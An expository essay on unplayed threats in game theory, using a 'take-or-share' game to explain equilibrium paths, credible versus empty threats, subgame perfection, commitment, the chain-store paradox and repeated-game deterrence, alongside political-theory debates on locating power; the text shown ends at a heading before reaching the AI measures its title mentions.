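# Unplayed threats as a source of power in game theory, and whether formal AI measures of power register them

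## What is an equilibrium path, and what lies off it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In many of these situations, one party gets its way because of what it would do if another crossed it. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because the firm already there would respond with a price war, and a state may leave a neighbour's province alone because the neighbour would fight for it. If the prospect of a price war or a border war is enough to deter, the war doesn't happen. An unplayed threat is a threat like these, which its holder never has to carry out because it shapes how others behave.

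Unplayed threats are hard to study because the threatened event never happens. If one firm stays out of a market because another would respond with a price war, a complete record of the market would show one firm selling and the other staying away, but no price war. Game theorists therefore specify what every player would do in every position, including positions that never come up, and then ask which of these intentions the other players have reason to believe. Most of the methods for doing this were developed between 1950 and 1975.

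### Trees, plans and paths

Game theorists draw a game with successive moves as a tree. Each fork is one player's turn, the branches are the moves that player can make, and every route through the tree ends in a set of payoffs, one number for each player. A payoff covers everything the player cares about, including any enjoyment of revenge. The tree also specifies what each player knows when choosing. In a game of perfect information, players know every earlier move when they choose. *Some introductory notes on game theory*, an appendix to a book on nuclear deterrence, uses chess as an example.

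The running example from here on, the take-or-share game, has perfect information, two players and at most two moves. A goes first and either shares or takes. If A shares, the game ends and each player gets 2. If A takes, B sees this and has a choice. B can accept, which leaves A with 3 and B with 0, or punish, which leaves A with 0 and B with 1. With payoffs in the order (A, B), the tree looks like this:

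```
A ── share ───────────────── (2, 2)
│
└─── take ─── B ── accept ── (3, 0)
              │
              └─── punish ── (0, 1)
```

Suppose A has a harvest that A should divide with B, and the punishment is a lawsuit that recovers part of B's share and leaves A with nothing. The analysis uses only the numbers.

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies one alternative at every point where the player might have to choose. In a small card game described in the deterrence appendix, "fold with a red card" is not a strategy, because it leaves out what to do with a black one. In the take-or-share game, A's two strategies are "share" and "take". B's two are "accept if A takes" and "punish if A takes", and B needs one of them even if A shares and B never gets a turn.

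The appendix suggests imagining that the players hand their plans to a referee, who looks up the right plan at each fork and moves down the tree. Suppose A's plan is "share" and B's is "punish if A takes". The referee follows A's plan to share, which ends the game, and never consults B's plan. The route the referee follows is the path of play. When the plans are in equilibrium (a term the next paragraphs define), this route is the equilibrium path, the sequence of moves the players actually make. B's planned punishment is an off-path response, a response at a point in the game that equilibrium play never reaches. In games with dice or randomised choices, a point is on the path if play reaches it with any probability above zero.

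An equilibrium is therefore more than its path. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a chapter of a game theory textbook (Rasmusen, 2005), describes the path as one line through the game tree and the equilibrium as the full set of plans, including responses to deviations. Rasmusen writes that a threat against deviation "has an influence even if it is never used".

### Solving the game from the end

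John Nash set out the field's basic solution concept, the Nash equilibrium, in his doctoral thesis and then in the article *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, although in some games the players must randomise to reach it.

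Backward induction is a simple way to find a solution to a game with perfect information. You start at the last decision, work out what the player there would choose, and replace that decision with the payoffs the choice leads to. You then do the same for the decision before it, and so on back to the first move.

In the take-or-share game, B decides last. B gets 1 from punishing and 0 from accepting, so B would punish. Taking therefore leads to (0, 1). A would get 0 from taking and 2 from sharing, so A shares. The solution is the pair "share" and "punish if A takes". The equilibrium path is the single move "share", so B never acts.

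If we remove the branch on which B punishes, taking gives A 3 instead of 0, so A takes and B ends up with 0. B gets 2 when the punishment is available, so the threat is worth 2 to B. If A did take, the most B could get by acting would be 1, so B gains more from having the punishment available and not needing it than from using it.

A does not have to be certain of B's response for this to work. In a paper on such games submitted in 1980, Rosenthal held that players should assign a probability to every later choice and reason backwards from those probabilities, much as a single decision-maker plans under uncertainty. If A thinks B will punish with probability *p*, taking is worth 3(1 − *p*) to A on average, and sharing is worth 2. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, so A will share if the chance of punishment is any higher.

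In longer games, the reasoning behind a move can depend on several positions that nobody reaches, including some where the first player would move again. Slantchev's lecture notes *Game Theory* (2008) work through an escalation game of this kind. A challenger can leave things alone, which gives both sides 0, or escalate. If the challenger escalates, the defender can give in (10 to the challenger, −10 to the defender) or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger can back down (−10 to the challenger, 10 to the defender) or attack (−15 each). The challenger would back down at that point, since losing 10 is better than losing 15. The defender, expecting that, would resist. The challenger, expecting resistance, leaves things alone. An observer sees only a challenger doing nothing, but the explanation depends on a decision the challenger would have faced two steps later. The challenger's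 plan has to include that decision, because without it there is no way to tell whether the first move was a good one.

Calling a strategy a plan is a little odd, because it can include moves at forks that the player's own first move has ruled out. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional reading of "strategy" does not match how theorists use the word, and that an equilibrium strategy describes both what a player will do and the considerations that make it the best thing to do. On that reading, "punish if A takes" is as much a part of A's reasoning as of B's intentions, because A expects B to punish taking and chooses accordingly.

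### A threat that B would not carry out

Changing one payoff reverses this result. If B loses more by punishing than it recovers, it gets −1 from punishing instead of 1. B can still say "if you take, I will punish", and A would still lose everything if B did. But the threat is empty in this version of the game because, once A has taken, B gets 0 from accepting and −1 from punishing, and so would accept. By backward induction, A takes and B accepts, with payoffs (3, 0).

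Nash equilibrium alone gives a less clear answer. The table below shows the payoffs for every combination of strategies in the empty version, again with A's payoff first.

| | B: accept if A takes | B: punish if A takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A: share** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **A: take** | 3, 0 | 0, −1 |

The backward-induction solution, "take" with "accept if A takes", is a Nash equilibrium, because A would drop from 3 to 2 by sharing and B would drop from 0 to −1 by punishing. "Share" with "punish if A takes" is also a Nash equilibrium. Given B's plan to punish, A would fall from 2 to 0 by taking. Given that A shares, B gets 2 under either plan, as the top row of the table shows, so B has nothing to gain by switching. As long as A shares, the threat doesn't lower B's payoff, however harmful punishing would be, because B never has to do it.

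The same reasoning applies to the game of massive retaliation in the deterrence appendix, where the stakes are larger. The Soviet Union may challenge the status quo, and the United States may answer with an all-out nuclear attack or submit. Both sides get 0 if there is no challenge and −10 if the United States attacks. If it submits, it gets −8 and the Soviet Union gets 8. "Attack if challenged" together with "no challenge" is a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is hard to believe, since an American government that actually faced the challenge would lose less by submitting.

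Nash's test lets these cases through because it checks only whether a plan is best at the start of the game, given the others' plans. Slantchev (2014) argues in *National Security Strategy* that B sees A's move before responding, so A should not worry about a response that B would drop on seeing that move. According to Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, theorists had long treated the order of moves as a matter of notation. They converted the tree into a table like the one above and looked for Nash equilibria there, but the table does not record that A goes first.

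Reinhard Selten, a German economist, brought timing back into the analysis in a 1965 paper on competition between a few large firms. Henderson, the editor of an encyclopedia of economics, translates its title as "An oligopoly model with demand inertia". Economists at the time said that established firms kept rivals out by charging low prices. By Gul's account, they had not asked why a rival should expect those prices to last once it had entered. Rasmusen's textbook version of the problem resembles the version with the empty threat. A newcomer gets 0 by staying out, 40 by entering if the incumbent tolerates it, and −10 by entering if the incumbent starts a price war. The incumbent earns 300 alone, 50 if it tolerates the newcomer and 0 if it fights. Staying out for fear of a price war is a Nash equilibrium here, but once the newcomer has entered, the incumbent earns more by tolerating it than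 by fighting.

Selten's remedy was to apply Nash's test to every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could stand as a game by itself. A subgame starts from a single position that the player about to move can identify, and it contains everything that can follow from there. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach.

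The take-or-share game has two subgames, the whole game and B's decision after A has taken. In the empty version, "share" with "punish if A takes" is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game but not of B's subgame, where punishing gives B −1 and accepting gives 0. The pair is therefore not subgame perfect. "Take" with "accept if A takes" is an equilibrium of both subgames, so it is subgame perfect. In the original version, punishing gives B 1, so "share" with "punish if A takes" is also an equilibrium of both subgames and the threat is credible.

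In this exact sense, a threat is credible if its holder would want to carry it out should the occasion arise. Credibility doesn't depend on how frightening the threat is or how firmly the holder speaks. The nuclear attack in the massive-retaliation game is as frightening as a response can be, but it is not credible. A message from B to A before the empty game would change no payoff, so A could ignore it. In *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to Nash, Selten and John Harsanyi, Mäler used the word "empty" for threats that it would not be in the player's interest to carry out. A player can sometimes make an empty threat credible, for instance by binding itself in advance, but that changes the game.

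We can also see why the empty threat fails without reasoning about subgames. Suppose A intends to share but takes by accident with some tiny probability *ε*. In the empty version, a plan to punish gives B *ε* less on average than a plan to accept, which breaks the tie in the top row of the table. In the original version, the plan to punish gives B *ε* more. Any chance of a slip, however small, therefore distinguishes a threat B would carry out from one B would not. Selten built a stricter test on this idea in a 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature and renamed the 1965 concept "subgame perfect".

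He needed the stricter test because subgame perfection can fail to rule out empty threats when players cannot see what has happened. If B knew only that A had done one of two harmful things, and not which, B's decision would not start from a single known position. It would therefore not form a subgame, and subgame perfection would not check it. Theorists have other refinements for those cases. They are not needed in the take-or-share game, because B always sees what A did. Each version of that game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, because no player is indifferent between any two endings.

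### Four versions of one game

From here on, the original game is the credible version. There are two further versions. The redundant version differs from the credible one only in that A gets 1 instead of 3 from taking unpunished. B would still punish taking, and the threat is credible, but A would share whatever B planned to do, because A prefers 2 to 1. In the no-punishment version, A's payoffs are the original ones, but B can only accept, so A takes. Sharing gives (2, 2) in all four versions.

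| Version | If A takes and B accepts | If A takes and B punishes | What B would do | Moves seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | punish | A shares | (2, 2) |
| Empty | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | accept | A takes, B accepts | (3, 0) |
| Redundant | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | punish | A shares | (2, 2) |
| No-punishment | (3, 0) | not possible | accept | A takes, B accepts | (3, 0) |

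Each of the other three versions changes one thing about the credible version. The empty version lowers B's payoff for punishing from 1 to −1. The redundant version lowers A's payoff for taking without being punished from 3 to 1, and the no-punishment version removes a branch.

Only the credible version contains an unplayed threat in the sense given at the start. The redundant version has the same equilibrium strategies, "share" and "punish if A takes", and B's response is also off the path. But if we remove the punishing branch, A still shares and B still gets 2. An off-path response can therefore be credible and harmful without affecting what happens.

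A spectator who saw only the moves and payoffs could not tell the credible version from the redundant one. In both, A shares, each player gets 2, and B does nothing. The games differ only in what A would get by taking and going unpunished. That never happens when players follow the equilibrium, so watching a thousand pairs of them do so would not help. The empty and no-punishment versions also look alike. In both, A takes and B accepts, and the spectator cannot tell whether B chose not to punish or never had the option.

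## In what sense can power lie in a response that is never made?

In the credible version of the take-or-share game, A shares because B would punish taking. B gets a good result and does nothing at all. Most people would say that B has some power over A, but it is hard to say where that power is. The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

1. B has power over A if B makes a difference to what A does.
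2. In the credible version, B's response to taking makes that difference.
3. B never makes the response.
4. A record of B's acts therefore contains no trace of B's power.

Political scientists standardly think of power as making a difference. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined power as a relation between people. Terry Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) restates Dahl's definition as saying that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. To find out what would otherwise happen in a game, we can use a removal test, deleting a player's response, solving the game again and comparing the results. By this test, B's punishment makes a difference in the credible version but not in the redundant one.

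The claim that B's response makes the difference needs rewording, because an event that never happens can't cause anything. When A chooses, B is ready to punish, and A expects that B would punish if A took. The claim should be that A would have taken if A had known that B would accept. This doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one.

B also never responds, but only because B has a single decision in this game and play never reaches it. Outside the game, people who hold threats usually do things that a record of their acts would include, such as keeping lawyers on retainer or holding military parades. The conclusion is therefore safe for the take-or-share game but too strong as a general rule. Even in the game, it covers only B's acts, since someone could discover B's power by comparing A's behaviour with and without the punishment available.

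### Causes that seem to come after their effects

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this general pattern in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions. People who expect someone to reward or penalise their conduct adjust it beforehand. An official who knows that the minister would refuse to sign a proposal drafts a different one, so the files contain no refusals.

In a 1953 paper on observing and measuring political power, Herbert Simon treated influence as a causal relation that runs one way, from the person with influence to the person influenced. Observers often decide which of two events is the cause by checking which came first. Simon saw that this method fails when people act on expected reactions, because the person under influence moves first. In the take-or-share game, A shares and B then leaves A alone. The order of events suggests that A's sharing caused B's restraint.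 It did, but B's readiness to punish also caused A's sharing, and no event in the sequence corresponds to that readiness.

One way round the problem is to check whether A's move varies with B's payoff from punishing. Suppose many pairs play with A's payoffs from the credible version, but B's payoff from punishing differs from pair to pair. If everyone knows the payoffs, A shares when B's payoff from punishing is above 0 and takes when it is below 0. A's move therefore depends on B's payoff, even though A moves first. With A's payoffs from the redundant version, A shares in every pair.

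Jack Nagel based a definition of power on this kind of dependence. Dahl had suggested that power requires a positive action by its holder, and Nagel (1968) questioned earlier conceptions of this sort in *Some questions about the concept of power*. In a 1975 book he defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between a person's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Under this definition, B can have power without acting. The definition also excludes causes that nobody would call powerful in the political sense, such as a forecast of hail that makes A harvest early, because hail has no preferences.

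We can apply the definition with a preference-sensitivity test, in which we change what a player wants, solve the game again and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose A has the harvest from the earlier illustration, and B stops caring about grain. Sharing and accepting are now both worth 0 to B, and suing is worth less than 0 because it still takes time and money. B would no longer sue, so A takes the grain instead of sharing it. B's wants therefore affect the outcome, as Nagel's definition requires.

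However, the result depends on which preference we change. Suppose B still values a successful lawsuit at 1 and accepting at 0, but now dislikes getting half the harvest and values sharing at −5. If A took the harvest, B would still sue, because B would be choosing only between 1 and 0. A therefore still shares, and B's readiness to sue leaves it with an outcome it dislikes. This shows that A shares because B prefers suing to accepting, and that B's liking for a shared harvest has no effect of its own. Nagel's definition fits unplayed threats best when a single desire explains both preferences, as B's desire for grain does in the original example.

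### Power and luck

B also gets 2 in the redundant version, but there B's threat contributes nothing. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, would have called this luck. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is how likely you are to get your way without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that likelihood. You have more power the more opposition you could overcome. In Lukes and Haglund's illustration, if Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

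Barry's definitions separate the credible version from the redundant one only if "trying" includes being ready to punish. If trying means only making a move, B gets 2 without trying in both versions, so both results are luck. If readiness counts as trying, B is decisive in the credible version, because it gets 2 if it is ready to punish and 0 if it isn't. In the redundant version B gets 2 either way, so its result is still luck.

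Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, proposed measuring a person's power by holding everything fixed except other people's preferences. We can do this by varying A's payoff from taking unpunished, which is 3 in the credible version and 1 in the redundant version. Since A gets 0 if punished, B's threat would secure sharing however high that payoff was. By Dowding's measure, B is therefore equally powerful in both versions. In the redundant version B is also lucky, because A has nothing to gain by taking. Whether B's power explains what A did is a separate question, and the two versions differ on it.

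The same distinction matters in a dispute about business and government. Dowding argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky". Elections and short time horizons keep politicians from moving towards socialism, so capitalists get what they want without having to act. But he added that politicians may also be afraid to go against business in case it intervenes. The argument about elections resembles the redundant version, while the one about fear describes an unplayed threat. To tell luck from power, Dowding considers what would happen if someone challenged the capitalists' interests. If they are merely lucky, they will be unable to respond. This test separates people who can respond from people who can't, but it doesn't separate the credible version from the redundant one, since B can respond in both.

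Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses, because a government's chances of re-election depend on what firms do in the ordinary course of trade. In the game, the punishing branch can be a normal commercial decision that nobody intends as a punishment. Because nobody has to make this kind of threat, it is easy to mistake for luck. They also argue that luck might explain a single match between a group's interests and the outcome, but that luck alone can't plausibly explain a match that persists for decades. The persistence is good evidence that there is something to explain, but it doesn't show that the explanation is a threat, because in the redundant version A would also share for decades.

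### Having a power and using it

Concluding that B has no power because B does nothing confuses a power with its exercise. Anthony Kenny, in a 1975 book on will and freedom, distinguished a power from both its exercise and its vehicle, which is whatever gives a thing the power. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate even in an unopened bottle. The exercise of that power is somebody getting drunk, and its vehicle is the alcohol. Peter Morriss later applied these distinctions to social power. He called equating a power with its exercise the exercise fallacy, and equating it with its vehicle the vehicle fallacy.

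David Hume is often cited for rejecting the distinction between a power and its exercise, which he called "entirely frivolous" in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. *Hume's Uses of the Power/Exercise Distinction* (2016) points out that he found later in the book that his account of the passions needed something like it. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Napel and Widgrén, 2005) quotes a passage in which an armed enemy walks past an unarmed Hume. Hume doesn't think himself in the enemy's power, because fear of the magistrate restrains the man as well as chains would. Yet the magistrate does nothing in this story, so if power existed only in its exercise, he would have none and Hume would have no reason to feel safe.

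Braham and Holler (2005), in *Essays in Power, Freedom, and Success*, take the distinction furthest. They write that a grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and that the United States Congress has the power to override a veto even if the president never vetoes a bill. They conclude that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences, because not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. Their example is a Robinson Crusoe who can't stand Wagner but is perfectly able to watch the Wagner opera on his laptop.

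In the Congress example, a president might sign every bill because he likes them all, or because he expects Congress to override a veto. Congress has the same ability in both cases, but that ability explains the president's conduct only in the second. Someone who avoids the exercise fallacy will therefore credit Congress with the power but still not know whether it has affected anything.

"Exercise" is also ambiguous. In the credible version, B doesn't exercise its ability to punish A, but its ability to get A to share by being ready to punish has an effect the whole time. Much of the puzzle in the opening argument comes from treating these two abilities as one.

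### Five places to look for B's power

If B has power without carrying out the threat, that power might lie in the threatened act, A's belief about it, the resources B would use, the rules that permit it, or B's whole strategy. These usually occur together. To tell them apart, we can start with the credible version and change one at a time, holding the rest fixed. The table uses the harvest story, in which the punishment is a lawsuit. The last column shows what A would actually get by taking, whatever A believes.

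| Change to the credible version | What A does | What A would get by taking |
|---|---|---|
| None | shares | 0 |
| Belief: A becomes sure that B would accept | takes | 0 |
| Act: the lawsuit would now leave A with 2.5, and A doesn't know | shares | 2.5 |
| Resources: B can no longer afford to sue, and A doesn't know | shares | 3 |
| Rules: the courts stop hearing such cases, and A doesn't know | shares | 3 |
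| Strategy: B decides to accept, and A doesn't know | shares | 3 |

A's move changes only when A's belief does. This is the best argument for placing the power in belief, and Hume made a version of it about government. In *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* he argued that the authority of the few over the many rests on opinion, and that fear and self-interest have influence only where certain opinions are already in place. Wolfgang Balzer (1992), in *A Theory of Power in Small Groups*, likewise defines exerting power partly by a believed causal connection between one person's action and the other's. But if power were only belief, B would lose its power in the second row, where A takes and B's lawsuit then leaves A with nothing. It seems more accurate to say that A has misjudged a power B still has. (People can also fear a threat with nothing behind it, a case taken up in the next section.)

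The case for locating power in the threatened act is that a threat works because of the harm the act would do. If A gets *h* when punished and thinks B will punish with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from taking is 3(1 − *p*) + *hp*, and A prefers to share when *p* is above 1/(3 − *h*). With *h* at 0, as in the original game, the threshold is 1/3. With *h* at −10, it falls to 1/13. With *h* at 2.5, A does better by taking even if B is certain to punish. A more harmful act can therefore make up for some doubt about whether B will punish, but not for A's certainty that B won't, and the punishment would hurt A exactly as much in the empty version as in the credible one.

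Morriss calls locating power in resources the vehicle fallacy. Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources relationally, since what money can do depends on how much other people have. B's legal fund is worth less if A can hire better lawyers. This is a good defence of measuring resources, and an analyst can count B's money without waiting for B to spend it. But B could have the same money and lawyers in the credible and empty versions, and simply find lawsuits more painful in the empty one.

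Braham and Holler place power in the game form, which is the list of players, moves and possible outcomes without anyone's preferences. The credible, empty and redundant versions differ only in their payoffs, so they share a game form. On this view B has the same power in all three and loses it only in the no-punishment version. That is a reasonable account of what B can do, but Braham and Holler also claim that a player's ability to extract concessions depends on what the players know and not on their preferences. The take-or-share game is a counterexample. The credible and empty versions have the same rules and information and differ only in how much B likes punishing, yet A concedes only in the credible one.

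Napel and Widgrén object on similar grounds. Other people respond to what they think a player wants, so its preferences help determine which outcomes it can bring about. They give the example of Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya, whose oil money could buy more or less abroad depending on what other governments thought he wanted to do with the goods. They had already built a numerical measure on this idea in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004). They also doubt that there is a firm line between a move a player can't make and one it would never want to make. Braham and Holler allow a true phobia to remove a move from the game form, and Napel and Widgrén answer that strong aversion shades into phobia. B's payoff from punishing is −1 in the empty version. If it were −1,000, we might as well say that B can't punish, and A would take in either case.

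The remaining answer is B's whole strategy, which has the advantage of including what B would do if A complied. In the take-or-share game B has no move after sharing, but suppose B could sue in either case and always would, leaving A with 0 each time. The lawsuit would be as harmful as before, B would have the same money to pay for it, and A would be certain that it was coming, but A would have no reason to share. A's reason to share comes from the difference between B's response to taking and B's response to sharing.

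Comparing the credible and empty versions favours this last answer. The rules are the same in both, the punishment would do A the same harm, and B's resources can be the same. The versions differ in whether B would punish, and therefore in what A believes. B's power over A is therefore best understood as B's readiness to respond differently to taking and sharing. Resources and rules make that readiness possible, and it affects A's choice through A's belief. In equilibrium that belief is correct, which is why the five seem to be the same thing until something changes. Readiness alone does not explain A's choice, since B is just as ready in the redundant version. A must also have something to gain by taking.

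### Cooperation, or a threat that works

A game looks like cooperation when A shares, both players get 2 and neither wants to change its plan. Moe complains that theories of political institutions tend to stop at this description. The economists and political scientists who built them began with voluntary exchange and looked for arrangements that benefit everyone and that no one wants to defect from. He writes that they often discuss power, but that it remains peripheral to the theory.

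Moe's main example is a robber who says "your money or your life". An economist can describe handing over the money as a voluntary exchange, because the victim prefers it to dying. Moe answers that the robber has removed the option of keeping both, so the victim chooses freely from what remains but is still worse off than before the robber arrived. Moe thinks many institutions work the same way. A winning coalition in a legislature sets up an agency, and everyone else must follow its rules or face the police. Most people follow the rules, so the police rarely have to act, and the agency can look like an arrangement everyone accepts.

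Moe's remedy is to state the baseline. In the credible version A gets 2. It would get 0 by taking and 3 if there were no punishment, so it gains 2 relative to the options B's threat leaves open and loses 1 relative to a world without the threat. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who reports only the gain will see cooperation. The loss doesn't make B a robber, since B may have every right to half the harvest, and Moe says that whether to call such a case coercion is partly a matter of words. He also says that the theory already has the tools to deal with coercion and that theorists need only take an interest in using them.

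Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, study self-enforcing institutions, in which each person's behaviour is a best response to what they expect of everyone else. These expectations cover behaviour off the path of play as well as on it. Merchants who never cheat may be honest because of what they expect to happen to cheats, so a description of the institution that omitted this expectation would not explain what sustains it.

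Greif and Laitin are mainly interested in how such institutions change. An institution can slowly alter the conditions that support it, but behaviour stays the same until these alterations reach a critical level. In the take-or-share game, suppose A shares every year, and B, with no reason to sue, gradually loses touch with lawyers and forgets how the courts work. B's payoff from punishing falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. As long as it is above 0, B would still sue, so A still shares. Once it drops below 0 and A knows it, A takes. Someone watching only the players' actions would have no warning of this, because the decline was in what B would have gained from a lawsuit it never brought.

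## When does an unplayed threat give its holder power?

B's threat works in the take-or-share game only if B would rather punish than accept. But most real threats would hurt the person who carried them out. Lawsuits and price wars cost money, and a nuclear attack invites retaliation. These cases resemble the empty version of the game, in which B gets −1 from punishing and 0 from accepting. Yet people do deter others with such threats, so something must make the threats believable.

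### Binding oneself in advance

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) distinguishes between telling an opponent what you would do anyway and threatening something you would have no reason to do. The second kind of threat works only if you first change your own incentives, or appear to. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

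B can do the same in the empty version. Suppose B bets 2 that it will sue if A takes. Accepting would then cost B 2 and suing would cost it 1, so B would sue. A therefore shares, and B pays neither the stake nor the lawyers. In Schelling's words, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end", and B is less likely to have to carry out a threat that is more certain.

Schelling also points out a weakness in the bet. Once A has taken, A can offer the third party a small sum to release B from the bet. Any offer is attractive to the third party, because it expects B to sue and so expects to collect nothing. B also prefers release, because it can then accept and get 0 instead of −1. If A foresees this, A takes. The bet therefore protects B only if the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons to refuse, such as a business that depends on never renegotiating.

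Other ways of making a threat convincing give the decision to someone else or remove it. Schelling says an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Slantchev describes armies that burned the bridges behind them and governments that considered giving the military control of nuclear weapons. He also mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that would automatically respond to any nuclear explosion on its territory by contaminating the atmosphere. The device deters nobody because the Soviets have not told the Americans about it.

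A can also bind itself. If A has irrevocably committed to taking before B makes the bet, B's commitment only ensures that both lose. A may also take a little at a time, a method Slantchev calls salami tactics. If a lawsuit costs B the same however much A has taken, B may be willing to sue over half the harvest but not over one sack of grain, nor over the next.

### Leaving the response to chance

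The nuclear threat in the massive-retaliation game was not credible because the United States would lose 10 by attacking and only 8 by submitting. Schelling argued that such a threat can still deter if war might break out without anyone choosing it. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, and the chance of a false alarm, a panic or a misread order goes up. Suppose a Soviet challenge leads to an accidental war with probability *q*, and the United States submits if there is no accident. The Soviet Union can then expect

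8(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 8 − 18*q*

from a challenge and 0 from leaving things alone. If *q* is above 4/9 it does better to leave things alone, even though it knows that the American government would submit if it kept control of events. If the prize were worth 1 instead of 8, a risk above 1/11 would be enough.

A threat like this can also stay credible after it fails to deter a challenge. If a government threatens certain retaliation and then does nothing, nobody will believe it next time. But if the Soviet Union issues a challenge and no accident follows, it has learned little about how dangerous the next crisis will be. Schelling compares this to surviving one turn of Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the game is safe.

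Schelling gives the example of a person in a rowing boat who wants a companion to row. "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe, since both would drown. Rocking the boat until the companion starts rowing is more persuasive, but it already exposes both to some of the threatened danger, so the threat is not unplayed. Schelling argues that threats meant to make someone act differ in timing from threats meant to stop them from acting. To make someone act, you usually have to start the danger yourself and stop it when they comply, whereas to keep someone from acting, you can arrange for the danger to start only if they act. If they never do, neither side runs the risk.

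### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten showed that it is harder than it looks to justify another source of credibility, in which a firm that faces many rivals in turn fights one to frighten the rest. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes the game. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one possible rival decides whether to enter after seeing what happened in earlier towns. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, each gets 2 if the store tolerates it and 0 if the store fights.

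The store would earn 40 if it tolerated all 20 rivals, and 85 if it fought the first three and this scared off the other seventeen. But in the last town the store has no later rivals to scare off, so it would tolerate the rival there, and that rival enters. Since nothing can change what happens in the last town, the store has no reason to fight in the nineteenth, and the nineteenth rival enters too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the store never fights.

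Selten himself found the conclusion hard to believe. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explain that it requires the next rival to remain certain that the store would tolerate its entry, even if the store had fought every earlier rival. The rival can be this certain only if the store's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

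Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about the store's preferences is enough to reverse the result. In their main example, a rival gains 1/2 if it enters and the store tolerates it, loses 1/2 if the store fights, and gets 0 by staying out. An ordinary store gets −1 from fighting, 0 from tolerating and more than 1 when the rival stays out. The rivals think there is a 1-in-10 chance that this store is unusual and prefers fighting. An ordinary store that tolerated one rival would reveal that it was ordinary, and every later rival would enter. It would therefore fight in the early towns, just as an unusual store would, and the rivals stay out because they can work this out.

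A rival with *n* towns left, counting its own, stays out if it thinks the chance of an unusual store is greater than (1/2)ⁿ. Suppose rivals initially put that chance at 1/10. With four towns left, the threshold is 1/16, so the rival stays out. With three left, the threshold is 1/8, and the rival enters because the chance of a fight is 40% and only a chance above 50% would keep it out. In a chain of 20 towns, the first seventeen rivals stay out. Even if rivals initially put the chance of an unusual store at only 1 in 1,000, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

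Nobody learns anything about the store while the rivals stay out, so the seventeenth rival still puts the chance of an unusual store at 1 in 10. The store's reputation in this model rests on what rivals think it would do to avoid being found out, not on a record of past fights. Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result in a model where rivals suspect the store may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the probability that the store ever fights, but the probability that its threat deters a rival does not.

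These models can work even if every rival knows that the store does not enjoy price wars. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the rivals need only be unsure whether the others know this too.

### How patient must the holder be?

If the game has no known last round, a threat can be credible even if both players know all the payoffs. Suppose A and B play the empty version every year, with no final year. A shares as long as B has punished A every time A took. If B ever fails to punish A for taking, A takes every year from then on and B accepts. Let *d* be B's discount factor, so B values a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff now.

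If A takes, B can accept and get 0 this year and every year after. Or B can punish, losing 1 now and getting 2 in every later year. Punishing is worth

−1 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = −1 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

This is at least 0 when 2*d* ≥ 1 − *d*, which means *d* ≥ 1/3. B would therefore carry out the threat if it valued next year's payoffs at least a third as much as this year's. If *d* is 0.9, punishing is worth 17 to B and accepting is worth 0.

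The other parts of the plan are also in the players' interests. While B is ready to punish, A gets 2 by sharing and would get 0 by taking. After a lapse, A gets 3 by taking and would get 2 by sharing, and B gains nothing from punishing because A will take next year anyway. The plan is therefore subgame perfect, and when both follow it, A shares every year and B never sues.

More generally, if punishing costs *c* and deterrence is worth *g* a year, B needs a discount factor of at least *c*/(*c* + *g*). A lawsuit that cost B 18 instead of 1 would require a discount factor of 0.9. Kreps and Wilson find the same threshold in their reputation model, where fighting costs a store 1 and each market that no rival enters is worth *a*. An ordinary store with a discount factor below 1/(*a* + 1) gives way to the first rival that enters. Even if B is patient, the threat fails if A and B both know which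 year is the last and both know the payoffs, because Selten's argument then applies.

### The threat of dismissal

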